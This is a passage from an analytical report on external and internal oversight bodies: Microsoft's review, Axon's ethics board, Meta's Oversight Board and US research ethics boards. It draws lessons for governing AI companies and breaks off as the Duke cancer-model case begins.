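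After Covington established the facts, Microsoft asked it to advise on improving the company's processes. Microsoft also gave the defence ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services had complied with the terms. That was fair to the ministry, but Microsoft mentions no similar opportunity for the employees who had complained or for Palestinians whose calls the unit had allegedly recorded.

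In August 2025 Microsoft promised to share the review's factual findings with the public. The final summary adds little to Smith's email. Microsoft says that the findings "remain the same" but does not explain which parts of the Guardian's report the evidence supported, how much data was involved or why the first review had missed it. It also does not mention the departures in Israel. A month earlier the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had joined Amnesty International and others in asking for the findings. After Haimovich's departure, EFF complained that "we shouldn't have to infer the connection" with the investigation.

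Such a vague finding is easy to overstate. In a July 2026 shareholder proposal, IPJC (2026), a Catholic social-justice group, wrote that Microsoft had "confirmed" the Guardian's claims, but Microsoft had said only that there was evidence for some of them.

### Protests, dismissals and new rules

Employees had been pressing the company well before the first review. Microsoft fired Hossam Nasr in October 2024 after he helped organise what the Associated Press described as an unauthorised vigil for Palestinians at its headquarters. Combs (2025) reported in *Microsoft Gaza accusations* that several employees interrupted a speech by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI business, a few weeks before the May statement. An engineer then shouted at Nadella during a keynote speech in May. In August protesters broke into Smith's office, according to Globes, and Microsoft fired two employees for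 what it called serious breaches of company policies.

Nasr's group, No Azure for Apartheid, regarded the first review as public relations and called for the full report. He described the September decision as a "significant and unprecedented win" but objected that most of the military's contract remained in place. By then, more than a dozen employees had been fired by Microsoft or arrested by police after protests.

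Most employers would discipline staff for breaking into an executive's office, whether or not their complaint was justified. But the first review relied heavily on staff interviews, and Nasr's dismissal may have made employees less candid, as the earlier departures may have at Google. No public evidence shows whether this happened.

Microsoft has since added another channel, Trusted Technology Review, through which employees can report concerns about how the company develops or deploys technology, anonymously if they wish. It also promised stricter checks before signing national-security contracts, a review of how it handles security clearances in some countries, regular policy reviews, and clearer guidance for staff. These measures could bring problems to head office sooner. But Microsoft employees will run the new channel, and the company has not committed to publishing future investigators'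 reports or letting anyone appeal to an outside body.

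## Axon's ethics board and Meta's Oversight Board

Some companies ask outsiders to judge their technology. In late March 2019, Google announced a council of eight outside advisers on AI, which lasted a little more than a week. As O'Brien and Lerman (2019) reported in *Real or artificial?*, one of the eight, Alessandro Acquisti of Carnegie Mellon University, pulled out within days. More than 2,400 employees signed a petition to remove another, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over past comments they considered anti-trans and anti-immigrant. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who had agreed to serve, thought political diversity on the council was sensible. Google dissolved the council, saying it could not work as intended "in the current environment."

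Schuett and colleagues think the appointments contributed to the failure of Google's council, and suggest that companies often do better to let a separate formation committee choose the first members. Such a committee might not have saved the council, because any group broad enough to reflect public opinion will include somebody many employees dislike. But it could at least have explained its choices before the petition began.

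Axon and Meta created boards that lasted much longer. Axon's board could only advise, but Meta promised to follow its board's rulings on individual posts.

### Axon follows its board on face recognition

Axon, the Taser maker, is also the main supplier of body cameras to US police. In 2018 it set up a board of outsiders to advise it on AI products for the police, "not to formally approve particular products", as the board put it in *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). By 2019 the board had eleven members, with backgrounds in computer science, law, policing and civil liberties. Axon chose the first members, who suggested later recruits, and the existing board ratified them.

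Each member of Axon's ethics board could receive up to $15,000 a year, made up of a $5,000 base payment and $5,000 for each of two full meetings. That is probably too little for a law professor or a retired police chief to depend on, and some members declined the meeting fee or gave it to charity. Axon also paid $20,000 to the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, to help staff the board. The centre's director, Barry Friedman, was a board member and later its chair.

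Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates Axon invited to join its ethics board declined, some partly because members had to sign confidentiality agreements. Members could discuss a product once Axon had made it public, but not one that Axon abandoned. This secrecy made it easier for Axon's engineers to be frank. It also meant that if the board talked Axon out of a bad idea early, outsiders wouldn't hear of it, so the board's public record probably understates its influence.

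In return, Axon made the board several promises, which the two called operating principles. Axon would discuss ethically risky products with the board before launching them, describe the data behind its algorithms and explain how people might misuse them. The Axon AI Ethics Board reported in 2019 that Axon had kept these promises and had never refused a request for information. Few outside reviewers of a company's products get as much access as the board had. Its members sent detailed questions to engineers and got detailed answers, and they appointed one member to hear concerns from Axon's staff.

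Axon's ethics board spent much of its first year on face recognition. For each proposed use, members first asked what problem it would solve and how likely it was to work, then considered the harm to privacy, the risk of racial bias and possible misuse. They concluded that the technology was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. At a minimum, it would have to become far more accurate and work equally well across races, ethnicities and genders. On the day the board's report came out, Axon agreed to keep face recognition off its products, according to the Policing Project's *Responding to call from ethics board, leading producer of police body cameras* (2019).

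Police agencies wanted the technology, so the decision went against Axon's interest, but the company gave up little at the time. Axon had told the board that none of its staff were working on adding face matching to a product. The next major disagreement was over a product that Axon's chief executive badly wanted to build.

### The Taser drone

Since at least 2019, Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, had promoted the idea of a drone that could fire a Taser. Axon's ethics board spent more than a year on a proposal for a narrow trial in which police would use such a drone only where it might keep an officer from firing a gun. In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against the trial. Its members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also set out the controls they thought a responsible trial would need and started work on a public report.

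Then a gunman attacked a primary school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, less than ten days later, Smith announced that Axon had begun developing Taser drones for schools and other public places. The board had never considered using them against mass shooters. Friedman told The Markup that he had "begged" Smith not to announce the plan without consulting the board, a step the operating principles required (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023).

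Nine of the twelve members resigned on 6 June. In the *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), which the Policing Project published, they said they had always understood their role to be advisory and had seen Axon reject their advice before. They objected to the plan's constant surveillance, which they had warned Axon against for years, and to the company's decision to bypass them. Only eight members had voted against the trial, so if all twelve were still serving, at least one who resigned had supported it. So disagreement about drones was probably not the only reason they resigned.

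Smith announced the same day that Axon was pausing the project. He said he had meant to "initiate a conversation" and called it unfortunate that members had withdrawn before Axon could address their technical questions (Balsamo, 2022, *Company halts plans for Taser drone*). A company may reasonably want to respond quickly to a national tragedy, and no advisory board can expect to win every argument. Axon could still have waited a few weeks for the board's opinion because, as Friedman pointed out, it did not expect to have a working product for a couple of years.

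The vote did not stop Smith from announcing the drone, but Axon paused the project within hours of the resignations. Schuett and colleagues list resignation, publicity and pressure from employees or shareholders among the ways to influence a company without legal power over it. Resignation is probably the strongest of these, but each member can resign only once, and the company then chooses whom to consult.

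In September 2022 Axon introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, with eleven members in the US and seven in the UK. Axon calls the council independent, but when The Markup looked into it a year later, an Axon executive vice president led it, and its operating principles and reports were not on Axon's website. The old board's reports were no longer there either. Axon has since published a year-end report on the council's work in 2023. The council reviews "a limited number of early stage products per year", according to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*.

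A foundation that held Axon shares complained that Smith had still not committed to following the new council's advice. In July 2023 Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. In September Axon said it was still exploring armed drones but had none for sale.

### Face recognition returns

In December 2025 Axon began testing face recognition on the body cameras of about 50 police officers in Edmonton, Canada. According to an Associated Press report in Sentinel Colorado, the system looked for about 7,000 people on police watch lists. Officers did not see the matches during the trial, and staff analysed them later at the station.

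Smith defended the trial in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* (2025). He wrote that the technology had become "significantly more accurate", that a person would check every match, and that Axon was doing early research, not launching a product. He also said Axon was proceeding "with insights from" its new council, but did not say what the council had advised or whether any members had objected.

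Outsiders can judge the trial partly because the old board published its reasons in 2019. The board had set two conditions for using face recognition on body cameras: greater accuracy and equal performance across groups. Smith addressed the first without giving error rates. On the second, Axon told the Associated Press that distance, lighting and camera angle could reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin. Axon may have good test results that it has not released, and Friedman has asked it to disclose them. If the board had advised Axon in private, few people outside the company would have known what to ask for.

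Axon also did not wait for a regulator's decision. Edmonton's police sent a privacy assessment to Alberta's privacy commissioner on the day they announced the trial. The commissioner's office warned that it had not approved the trial, and the police replied that they had to submit an assessment but did not need approval, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*. Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned from Axon's ethics board in 2022, told The Markup that ethics is good "but law needs to be a backstop".

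### How an appeal to Meta's board works

Meta's Oversight Board began work in 2020 and decides disputes about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It can overrule the company, a power Axon's board lacked.

One recent case concerned a deepfake, a realistic fake made with AI, that misrepresented a British local politician's views on immigration. Meta decided to leave the video on Facebook. Under the Oversight Board's rules, a user who wants a post like this removed must exhaust Meta's own appeals process before asking the board to review the decision. A committee of board members selects a small number of cases, favouring those that affect many people or raise a difficult question about Meta's rules.

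A five-member panel then considers the post, the user's statement, public comments and Meta's answers to its questions. It judges Meta's decision against the company's published rules and values and against international human rights standards. The whole board reviews the panel's draft, and a majority must approve it before publication. In September 2026 the board overturned Meta's decision on the deepfake, ruling in *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) that Facebook should remove the video because it contained hate speech against refugees. Meta must carry out such rulings, normally within seven days, unless doing so would break the law.

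The Oversight Board's process is adjudication in Fuller's sense because users can argue their case. Users can bring a case without Meta's permission, and Meta can also refer cases.

However, a ruling binds Meta only on the post in dispute. Meta has promised to treat identical posts in a similar context the same way, but only where it finds this feasible. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules or to how it enforces them. Meta must reply to these recommendations in public, but it can reject them. In the same September decision, the board ordered Meta to remove two deepfake videos, one showing the politician, a Scottish councillor, and the other a Muslim campaigner, and made nine recommendations, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*.

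### The trust that pays the board

Meta pays for the Oversight Board indirectly. It gives money to a trust several years in advance, the trust funds a separate company, and that company contracts with the board's members. Schuett and colleagues put the annual budget at $20 million in 2023. The board then had 22 part-time members, who reportedly earned six-figure sums.

Meta appointed the trustees, and the trustees formally appoint the Oversight Board's members. A committee of the board reviews new candidates' qualifications and background before proposing them, and anyone may suggest a name. Members serve three-year terms that can be renewed twice, for a maximum of nine years.

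Meta funds its Oversight Board in advance, so it cannot respond to an unwelcome ruling by stopping the next month's salaries. But the money eventually runs out, and Meta decides whether to provide more. A member who earns a six-figure sum for part-time work on Meta's board has more to lose if the funding stops than Axon's members did, since they received small fees and had other jobs.

In *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections*, Stephen Neal, who chairs the trust, explained that the Oversight Board's co-chairs had joined the managers of the company that runs the board, bringing strategy, budget and operations together. This gives the people who decide cases more control over their resources, and may also make them think more about how to keep Meta's support.

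### Why the overturn rate says little about Meta's errors

Meta's Oversight Board can decide only a tiny share of the appeals it receives. It counted more than a million appeals in its annual report for 2021, its first full year, but decided only 20 cases that year. It overturned Meta in 14 of them, or 70%, which might suggest that Meta gets most of its decisions wrong.

The Oversight Board's overturn rate depends mostly on how its members choose cases, so it doesn't measure how often Meta is wrong. Members pick cases that look important or doubtful. If Meta had been wrong in 2% of a million appealed decisions, the board would have had 20,000 mistakes to choose from, and if Meta had been wrong in 10%, 100,000. In either situation, the board could have chosen the same 20 cases and overturned the same 14.

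Two other things push the overturn rate up. People seldom appeal decisions they agree with, so appealed decisions are more likely to be wrong than Meta's decisions as a whole. Meta also looks at a post again once the board shows interest in the case, and sometimes admits its mistake before the panel rules. The board still counts the original decision as overturned.

A body that does not hand-pick important cases can also disagree with companies at a high rate. Appeals Centre Europe, which reviews social media companies' decisions for users in the EU, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, and more than half were eligible for review. It disagreed with the companies in 59% of the disputes where it could see the content, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). This figure is not the companies' error rate either, because it covers only decisions that users chose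 to dispute. To measure Meta's error rate, someone independent would have to check a random sample of all its decisions, including those nobody appealed.

The board's overturn rate is still evidence that its members are willing to rule against the company that funds them. Google's reviewers and Microsoft's first review gave outsiders no comparable record. But removing or restoring one video costs Meta almost nothing, so these fourteen rulings against Meta do not show how the board would rule if a single decision could cost the company a billion dollars.

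### Recommendations, and how to count them

The board's recommendations can affect far more people than its rulings. In February 2024 it considered a video edited to make President Biden appear to touch his adult granddaughter inappropriately. The board agreed with Meta that the video could stay up because it did not break the company's rule on manipulated media, which covered only videos that AI had altered to make people appear to say things they had not said. But the board called the rule incoherent. Meta began labelling AI-made and altered content that year, a bigger change than most rulings against the company have led to. The board lists the labelling among the results of its recommendations.

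The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 317 recommendations since 2021 and classes 74% of them as implemented, in progress or work that Meta says it already does. Social Media Today later reported that Meta had "implemented" 75% of more than 300 recommendations. That wording makes the record sound better than the board's does, because recommendations in progress may never be finished and those that describe existing work have changed nothing.

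Meta's own figures give a more detailed picture. By December 2025 it had responded to 326 recommendations, according to Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. Meta lists 89 of them in an appendix on the second half of 2025:

| Subject | Complete | In progress | Long term | No further updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Policy | 6 | 34 | 3 | 0 |
| Enforcement | 7 | 13 | 9 | 1 |

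Only 21 of the 89 recommendations were complete, and most policy recommendations were still in progress. The list covers a single half-year, so it cannot show what share of all the board's recommendations Meta has carried out. Meta also classifies its own progress, although the board runs a separate public tracker.

The board clearly thinks Meta has done too little about deepfakes. In June 2026 it suggested easier ways for ordinary people to report sexualised deepfakes (Moon, 2026, *The Oversight Board says Meta needs to do more*). In September it called Meta's rules on deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" and asked the company to prioritise user reports of AI content (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*). Two years after the Biden case, the board could still force Meta to remove particular deepfakes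 but not to write better rules.

### What Meta did not tell the board

The Oversight Board's members can watch a disputed video themselves, but they need Meta's help to understand the systems behind Meta's decisions, and the company has not always been candid.

In 2021 Meta, then called Facebook, asked the Oversight Board to review its suspension of Donald Trump. The company did not mention cross-check, a programme that gave extra review to posts by prominent users. When the board asked about the programme, the company said it applied to only a small number of decisions. The Wall Street Journal then reported from leaked documents that cross-check covered millions of accounts. The board said Facebook had not been "fully forthcoming", and the company admitted its answer could have been misleading. As with Microsoft's work for the Israeli military, outsiders learned the important facts from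 a leak to a newspaper.

Schuett and colleagues suggest that a board guard against this by building relationships with a few trusted employees and checking sources against each other. Axon's board seems to have had better access to its company's plans, through briefings, written questions and a member whom staff could approach directly, but it could do less with what it learned.

Meta can also change its rules without asking the board. In January 2025 it ended its fact-checking programme in the US and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. Three months later, the board complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily and outside its normal procedure, and had not said publicly whether it had first assessed their effect on human rights. The board could not delay the changes, and in later cases it had to apply the new rules, though it could still measure them against human rights standards.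 In December 2025, Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* covered the board's report on its first five years, in which the board claimed to have won more transparency and accountability from Meta but acknowledged frustrations.

### Could AI companies have such a board?

The Oversight Board decides whether users' posts should stay up, including posts made with AI. Its binding rulings do not cover how Meta trains or tests AI models, or whether it releases them. It can recommend better labels for deepfakes, but it cannot order Meta to change a model that produces them. It planned to start reviewing suspended accounts in 2026, which would widen its remit but still exclude the design of AI systems.

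Schuett and colleagues have proposed something closer to an oversight board for AI developers, an outside ethics board that could review a model's release, commission independent tests and perhaps veto or delay the release. It could work for several companies at once, which would spread the cost and build up expertise. They also consider a "meta oversight board" to supervise the ethics boards of different companies. But they expect few companies to accept binding decisions, because that would mean giving up real power. When they wrote in 2023, Meta's Oversight Board was the only ethics board they knew of that could make binding decisions. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by comparison, is part of the company's own board of directors.

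The Oversight Board may try to extend its model beyond Meta. It mentioned early discussions with other technology companies in its five-year report, according to *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years*, a summary by the aggregator Particle.news. This is thin evidence, and the summary does not show that any AI developer has agreed to take part.

Such a board would face harder cases than Meta's does. A panel can usually understand a disputed post by looking at it, with some help on language and context. To decide whether a model was unsafe, a panel would need test results, logs and probably access to the model itself, all held by the developer. Complying with a ruling could also be more damaging. Meta can delete a video in seconds, but a developer that withdraws a model may lose much of its revenue and break the products its customers have built on it. A company might therefore accept binding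 rulings on narrower questions first, such as whether it completed the tests it had promised to run before a release.

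## Research ethics boards and the institutions they belong to

Axon's ethics board could only advise, and Meta's board has binding power over little more than individual posts. In the US, an institutional review board (IRB) can stop its own university or hospital from running a study. IRBs get much of their power from a 1974 law that Congress passed after the Tuskegee scandal. The US Public Health Service had recorded the progress of syphilis in African American men for decades and had not offered them penicillin even after it became the standard treatment.

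### What the US rules protect

Two sets of federal regulations now govern institutional review boards (IRBs). The Common Rule (45 CFR 46) covers research on people that is conducted or funded by federal agencies. A parallel set (21 CFR 56) covers research on products that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, such as drugs and medical devices. *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), from the Department of Health and Human Services, reproduces the Common Rule. The FDA's rules on IRB membership are nearly identical to the Common Rule's and follow *§ 56.106 Registration* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

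An IRB must have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and an unaffiliated member, meaning someone who has no other tie to the institution and no close relative with one. A member with a conflicting interest in a study may give the board information about it but may not otherwise take part in the review. If the board refuses a study, it must give the researcher written reasons and a chance to respond.

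The most valuable protection is that an institution's managers may block a study the board has approved, but may not approve one it has not. The FDA's version of this rule is in eCFR's *§ 56.112 Review by institution*. A university president who wants a lucrative drug trial therefore cannot overrule a board that rejects it. Under such a rule, Axon could not have run the Taser drone trial that its ethics board voted against in 2022.

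The other protections are weaker than they appear. One unaffiliated member cannot outvote four colleagues. The board can also vote without that member present, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, notes in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023). The membership rules do not specify who appoints members, how long they serve or whether the institution may remove them.

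The Common Rule also protects researchers from arbitrary refusals more carefully than it protects subjects from careless approvals. A board must explain a refusal to the researcher, but it need not explain an approval to anyone. It must keep minutes that record the votes and summarise any disputed issues. Federal officials may inspect these minutes, but the rule does not require the board to publish them. For some low-risk studies, one experienced member can approve the research, but only the full board can refuse it.

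### Appeals

Neither set of US regulations requires an appeal to a different body, and institutions' policies vary. At Johns Hopkins Medicine, a researcher can appeal in writing, but the appeal goes back to the board that refused the study (*109.6a Organization Policy on IRB Actions to Disapprove Research*, 2020). Middle Tennessee State University allows no appeal and tells researchers not to take a refusal to university executives (*Appealing IRB Decision*). The University of Utah IRB accepts appeals against refusals, required revisions and findings that a researcher broke the rules, and the institution cannot override the result.

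There is good reason for this caution, because a university that could send every refusal to a second committee of its own choosing could easily bypass the first.

In Canada and the UK, researchers can appeal a refusal to different ethics reviewers. Canada's Tri-Council Policy Statement requires institutions that receive money from the main federal research funders to provide an appeal once a board has reconsidered a study and refused it again. The appeal committee cannot include anyone from the original board. It can approve the study, and its decision is final. But the institution normally sets up that committee too, so the appeal may stay within the institution. In the UK, the committees that review health service research belong to a national system, not to the hospital or university running the study. If a researcher appeals an unfavourable opinion, a different committee considers the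 application.

Only researchers can use these appeals. A research subject who thinks a board should never have approved a study can complain or sue, but has no equivalent right to have a second committee review the approval. An AI company that copied this arrangement would let its product managers appeal a refusal, but would not let people who say its product harmed them appeal an approval.

### Members with ties to industry

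Recusal works only if members declare their conflicts and stay out of the vote. Eric Campbell, a health policy researcher at Massachusetts General Hospital, and colleagues have twice surveyed members about whether they do. *Financial relationships between institutional review board members and industry* (2006) sampled 893 IRB members at 100 academic institutions, and 67.2% responded. Of those, 36% had had at least one relationship with industry in the previous year. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Financial ties found among clinical trials*, these included consulting, research funding, royalties, shares and seats on company boards. A third of respondents said their institution had no formal process for disclosing such ties or they did not know of one.

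A tie to industry creates a conflict only when the board reviews a study that affects the company. Campbell's team therefore also asked members what they did in that situation. The team repeated the survey in 2014 and published a comparison in 2015, using answers from 439 members in 2005 and 493 in 2014. All were at the most research-intensive medical schools and teaching hospitals.

| | 2005 | 2014 |
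|---|---|---|
| Members with any tie to industry | 37% | 32% |
| Members with a conflict who did not always disclose it | 45% | 20% |
| Members with a conflict who voted anyway | 35% | 25% |

Disclosure improved considerably. The fall in voting was not statistically significant, according to The Scientist's *More Transparency in IRB-Industry Ties*, so it may have been due to chance. The fall in the share of members with industry ties was not significant either. About a third of the members surveyed in 2014 did not know whether their institution had a conflict-of-interest policy, which may explain some of the rule-breaking.

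The voting figures are percentages of the members who reported a conflict, a much smaller group than all members. The Harvard Gazette (2009) was unclear about this when it wrote that a third of the respondents to the first survey had voted on such a study.

The Gazette was reporting a separate survey of IRB chairs. Every chair who had recently dealt with a member's conflict said that no conflicted member had voted. The two surveys asked different people about different periods, so the chairs may have been right about their own boards. But members elsewhere admitted to such votes, and a chair can honestly vouch for colleagues and still be wrong.

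Campbell's surveys probably understate the problem, since they relied on people to report their own misconduct. More than 85% of the members in the first survey said they had never thought a colleague's industry ties improperly affected that colleague's decisions, but this is weak reassurance because bias is hard to see in others. The surveys also did not examine what the boards decided, so they contain no evidence that conflicted votes led boards to approve bad studies.

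Recusal also cannot resolve a conflict of interest that the whole institution shares. A university earns money and prestige from clinical trials. If every IRB member whose employer stood to gain from a study were recused, often only the unaffiliated member would remain. According to GAO, federal regulations do not require IRBs to manage such conflicts. Employees who review their own company's AI products all have the same conflict, however careful they are about their personal shareholdings.

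### A fictitious device

Independent IRBs are separate from the institutions whose research they review, so those institutions can't pressure them as an employer could. But many are businesses that charge for their reviews, so they depend on keeping clients.

In 2009 GAO told Congress how it had tested three research ethics boards (Kutz, 2009, *Human Subjects Research*). Its investigators invented a medical device company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a device to be implanted in women after surgery. The device matched several of the FDA's examples of products that pose a significant risk. The investigators then asked the boards to approve a trial on people.

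One board asked for a consent form written at a fifth-grade reading level, and then approved the trial by seven votes to none. In its minutes, the board described the device as "probably very safe". The investigators had falsely claimed that the FDA had cleared the device for sale, and the board accepted this as a reason not to assess the risk. A quick search of the FDA's public database would have found no such clearance.

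The other two boards asked so many technical questions that the investigators gave up. A member of one later called the proposal the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". Both boards had noticed the lack of adequate evidence of safety, but neither questioned the researcher's forged papers.

ProPublica's *Reports show weaknesses in oversight of clinical trials* identified the first board as Coast IRB, of Colorado. Coast admitted that it had been "mistaken despite the best of intentions", promised reforms, and later closed.

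GAO's investigators also set up a fake IRB with a mailbox for an office and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it plans to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery, and five others enquired. HHS registered the fake board and accepted it as the reviewer for the fake device company. Officials told GAO they did not check whether the information in such applications was true.

GAO's test was damning for Coast, but it is weak evidence of how often paid boards fail. GAO approached only three paid boards, chosen partly because they required little initial paperwork, and two of them objected to the proposal. It did not send the same proposal to any university board.

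### Are for-profit boards worse?

The question has become more important since 2009. Independent boards make up about 2% of US institutional review boards, but their share of the drug research in FDA data rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021. Two companies backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, handled about 92% of the independent boards' share, or roughly 44% of the total. The data are incomplete, and the pandemic may have reduced the number of trials that university boards reviewed in 2021.

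Most of the 11 experts GAO consulted worried that private investors' emphasis on profit or speed might have made these boards less attentive to possible harm. Three said a for-profit board might be more inclined to approve a study quickly to satisfy a client. Senator Warren's office (2023) went further, describing the report as raising concerns about conflicts of interest and oversight gaps that the "private equity takeover" had worsened. GAO reported those concerns but did not find that for-profit boards made worse decisions.

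Defenders of independent boards have a reasonable case. University boards rely largely on unpaid staff who have other work, whereas independent boards can pay their members, hire trained staff and meet several times a week. In GAO's small sample, two independent boards took about three weeks to give final approval, and two boards attached to institutions took about 18 weeks. Some of that delay may come from university boards trying to improve a study's design, which is useful but not always necessary to protect the subjects. Several independent boards also bar sales staff from membership and forbid members to own shares in the company. A university that wants a grant also has a stake in its board's decision.

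Inspection records do not settle whether independent boards perform better or worse than other institutional review boards (IRBs). Between 2010 and 2021, the FDA found violations serious enough for official action in 7% of its inspections of independent boards, compared with 4% of all its IRB inspections. But the most common problems in its warning and restriction letters were poor minutes and missing written procedures, and a board that keeps poor minutes may still make good decisions. HHS's research protection office found that IRBs had broken rules in 52% of its routine inspections over the same period, but none of those inspections covered an independent board. The two agencies inspect different things, so their figures cannot be combined into a ranking.

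Nobody has a validated measure of how well IRBs protect people. Researchers can measure how long a review takes, whether the board keeps proper records, and whether members and researchers are satisfied with the board's work. It is much harder to tell whether a board's decisions prevented harm, because sponsors, doctors and research staff also affect what happens to subjects.

Experts can also disagree about what a board should have decided. Between 2004 and 2009, doctors at 22 US sites compared higher and lower oxygen levels for premature babies. More babies died in the lower-oxygen group, while a potentially blinding eye disease was more common in the higher-oxygen group. HHS's research protection office ruled in 2013 that the lead university's IRB had approved consent forms that left out foreseeable risks. The office then suspended its enforcement action until it could issue guidance to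 IRBs on what counted as a foreseeable risk, which it was still working on almost ten years later.

GAO listed several ways to judge boards, including having peers observe their meetings and giving them mock proposals with known ethical flaws. Using mock proposals regularly would make GAO's 2009 test routine, and with enough of them it could show how often a board misses a serious problem. AI companies could test their reviewers similarly by adding invented complaints whose truth someone outside the review team already knows, and could publish the results.

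HHS and the FDA discussed such measures with experts in 2023 and 2024 but have not adopted them. After the meetings, GAO nevertheless marked its recommendation on the subject as implemented. The FDA found that independent boards reviewed about half of the research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it chose for inspection. It now plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years.

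Experiments on environmental auditors suggest that their findings depend partly on who chooses and pays them. GAO cites no such experiment on IRBs. The financial pressure on for-profit boards is a good reason to check their work, but it isn't evidence that a university's own board would do better.

### The death of Dan Markingson

A case at the University of Minnesota shows what can happen when an institution has to answer a complaint about research its own board approved. In 2003, Dan Markingson, a young man with schizophrenia, joined a trial of antipsychotic drugs there, funded by the drug company AstraZeneca. He killed himself in 2004.

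Stephen Olson, the psychiatrist treating Markingson, had recruited him into the study and received industry funding for it, according to the Star Tribune's *Legislative auditor*. Markingson's family did not believe he was well enough to consent. Carl Elliott, a bioethicist at the university and one of its fiercest critics, alleged in Mother Jones' *University of Minnesota Blasted for Deadly Clinical Trial* that Olson had used the threat of involuntary commitment to coerce Markingson. An IRB reviewing the trial plan could have spotted the danger of letting psychiatrists recruit their own patients, but it could not have known how one of them would later treat a particular patient.

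After newspaper reports in 2008 raised questions about the case, university officials maintained for years that earlier reviews had found no fault. Those reviews included an FDA inspection in 2005 and a lawsuit by Markingson's mother. But a judge had dismissed her claims against the university because it was legally immune, without deciding whether it had treated her son properly. The university's list of reviews, like Google's "11 distinct reviews" of LaMDA, suggested a broader examination than the reviewers had carried out.

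In June 2014 James Nobles, Minnesota's legislative auditor, agreed to investigate. His office works for the state legislature, so the university could not choose him or limit what he published. According to MPR News' *Auditor* (2014), he said that some external review was always a better way to achieve transparency and accountability.

In March 2015, Nobles reported "serious ethical issues and numerous conflicts of interest" and found that the university had made misleading statements about how thorough the past reviews were (Minnesota Daily, *After scathing report, U halts drug trials*). The university also had a financial incentive to recruit Markingson (Associated Press, *Audit*). Nobles called the university's response to the case "insular and inaccurate" and said it had seriously harmed the university's credibility (MPR News, *Legislative auditor blasts U over ethics, conflicts in drug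 trial patient's suicide*, 2015).

He did not blame the trial for Markingson's death. According to the Associated Press (2015), it was impossible to know whether taking part had caused Markingson to kill himself. The university could have admitted from the start that recruiting him raised serious ethical questions without conceding that the study had caused his suicide.

A month before Nobles reported, a panel of outside experts had recommended changes to how the university protected research subjects. The university had commissioned that review after pressure from its faculty, so an institution can sometimes get frank criticism from reviewers it hires. But the panel was asked to examine current practice, not to decide what had happened to Markingson. Nobles urged legislators to bar new drug studies in the psychiatry department until the university had carried out the panel's recommendations.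 Eric Kaler, the university's president, immediately suspended recruitment to its psychiatric drug trials.

In June, Nobles's office published a second review, which partly cleared the university. It found no other deaths among patients taking part in the department's industry-sponsored studies, according to MinnPost's *Legislative Auditor review says U of M psychiatry department ‘inadequate’ in reporting* (2015). Outsiders had good reason to believe this favourable finding because the same office had condemned the university three months earlier. However, the office also concluded that some researchers had not properly reported adverse events (medical problems that subjects suffer during a study), which weakened the finding.

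The university later stopped psychiatrists from recruiting patients they were also treating, as Olson had done. Elizabeth Stawicki of the auditor's office told the Star Tribune that she was encouraged, but that "these are just steps".

### How far AI companies resemble universities

AI companies share several of these weaknesses. Coast IRB took an applicant's word for something it could have checked, and Microsoft's first review seems to have made a similar mistake with its interviews. When new allegations appeared, Microsoft cited that review in its defence, much as the University of Minnesota had cited the reviews of Markingson's death.

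An IRB's refusal legally binds its institution, and federal agencies can inspect the board and restrict its work. Inspections and penalties are rare, but a university cannot abolish its IRB over an awkward decision and continue federally funded research on people. No comparable law protected Google's short-lived ethics council. Under an IRB-style rule, a formal refusal by Google's reviewers would have stopped the launch of Bard.

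IRBs also spend most of their time approving study plans, so their record is a poor guide to how well an internal body would settle a dispute about something that has already happened. They can suspend a study that has caused unexpected serious harm, and they investigate researchers who break the rules. But in Minnesota, it took an auditor from outside the university to settle the questions that could still be answered, almost eleven years after Markingson died.

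Research ethics boards' remit would be too narrow for many disputes about AI. Under the Common Rule, boards should weigh the risks to the people in a study, but not the possible long-range effects of applying the findings, such as effects on public policy. A board reviewing a trial of face recognition on police cameras could consider whether the trial endangered the people it filmed, but would not be supposed to consider whether the police should have the technology at all, which was the main question for Axon's ethics board.

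## Duke University's review of a disputed cancer-prediction model

In late 2009 Duke University asked two outside statisticians whether a model built by its researchers was fit to choose chemotherapy for cancer patients. The statisticians supported the model, and Duke restarted three clinical trials that used it. But the model did not work, and some of the data behind it were false. This is probably the closest precedent outside the AI industry for a company ruling on a technical complaint about its own system.

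### Choosing drugs by gene activity

The same chemotherapy drug may work for one patient and not another. Starting in 2006, Anil Potti, a cancer researcher at Duke, and Joseph Nevins, who ran the laboratory where Potti worked, published papers claiming that gene activity in a tumour could predict which drugs would work against it.

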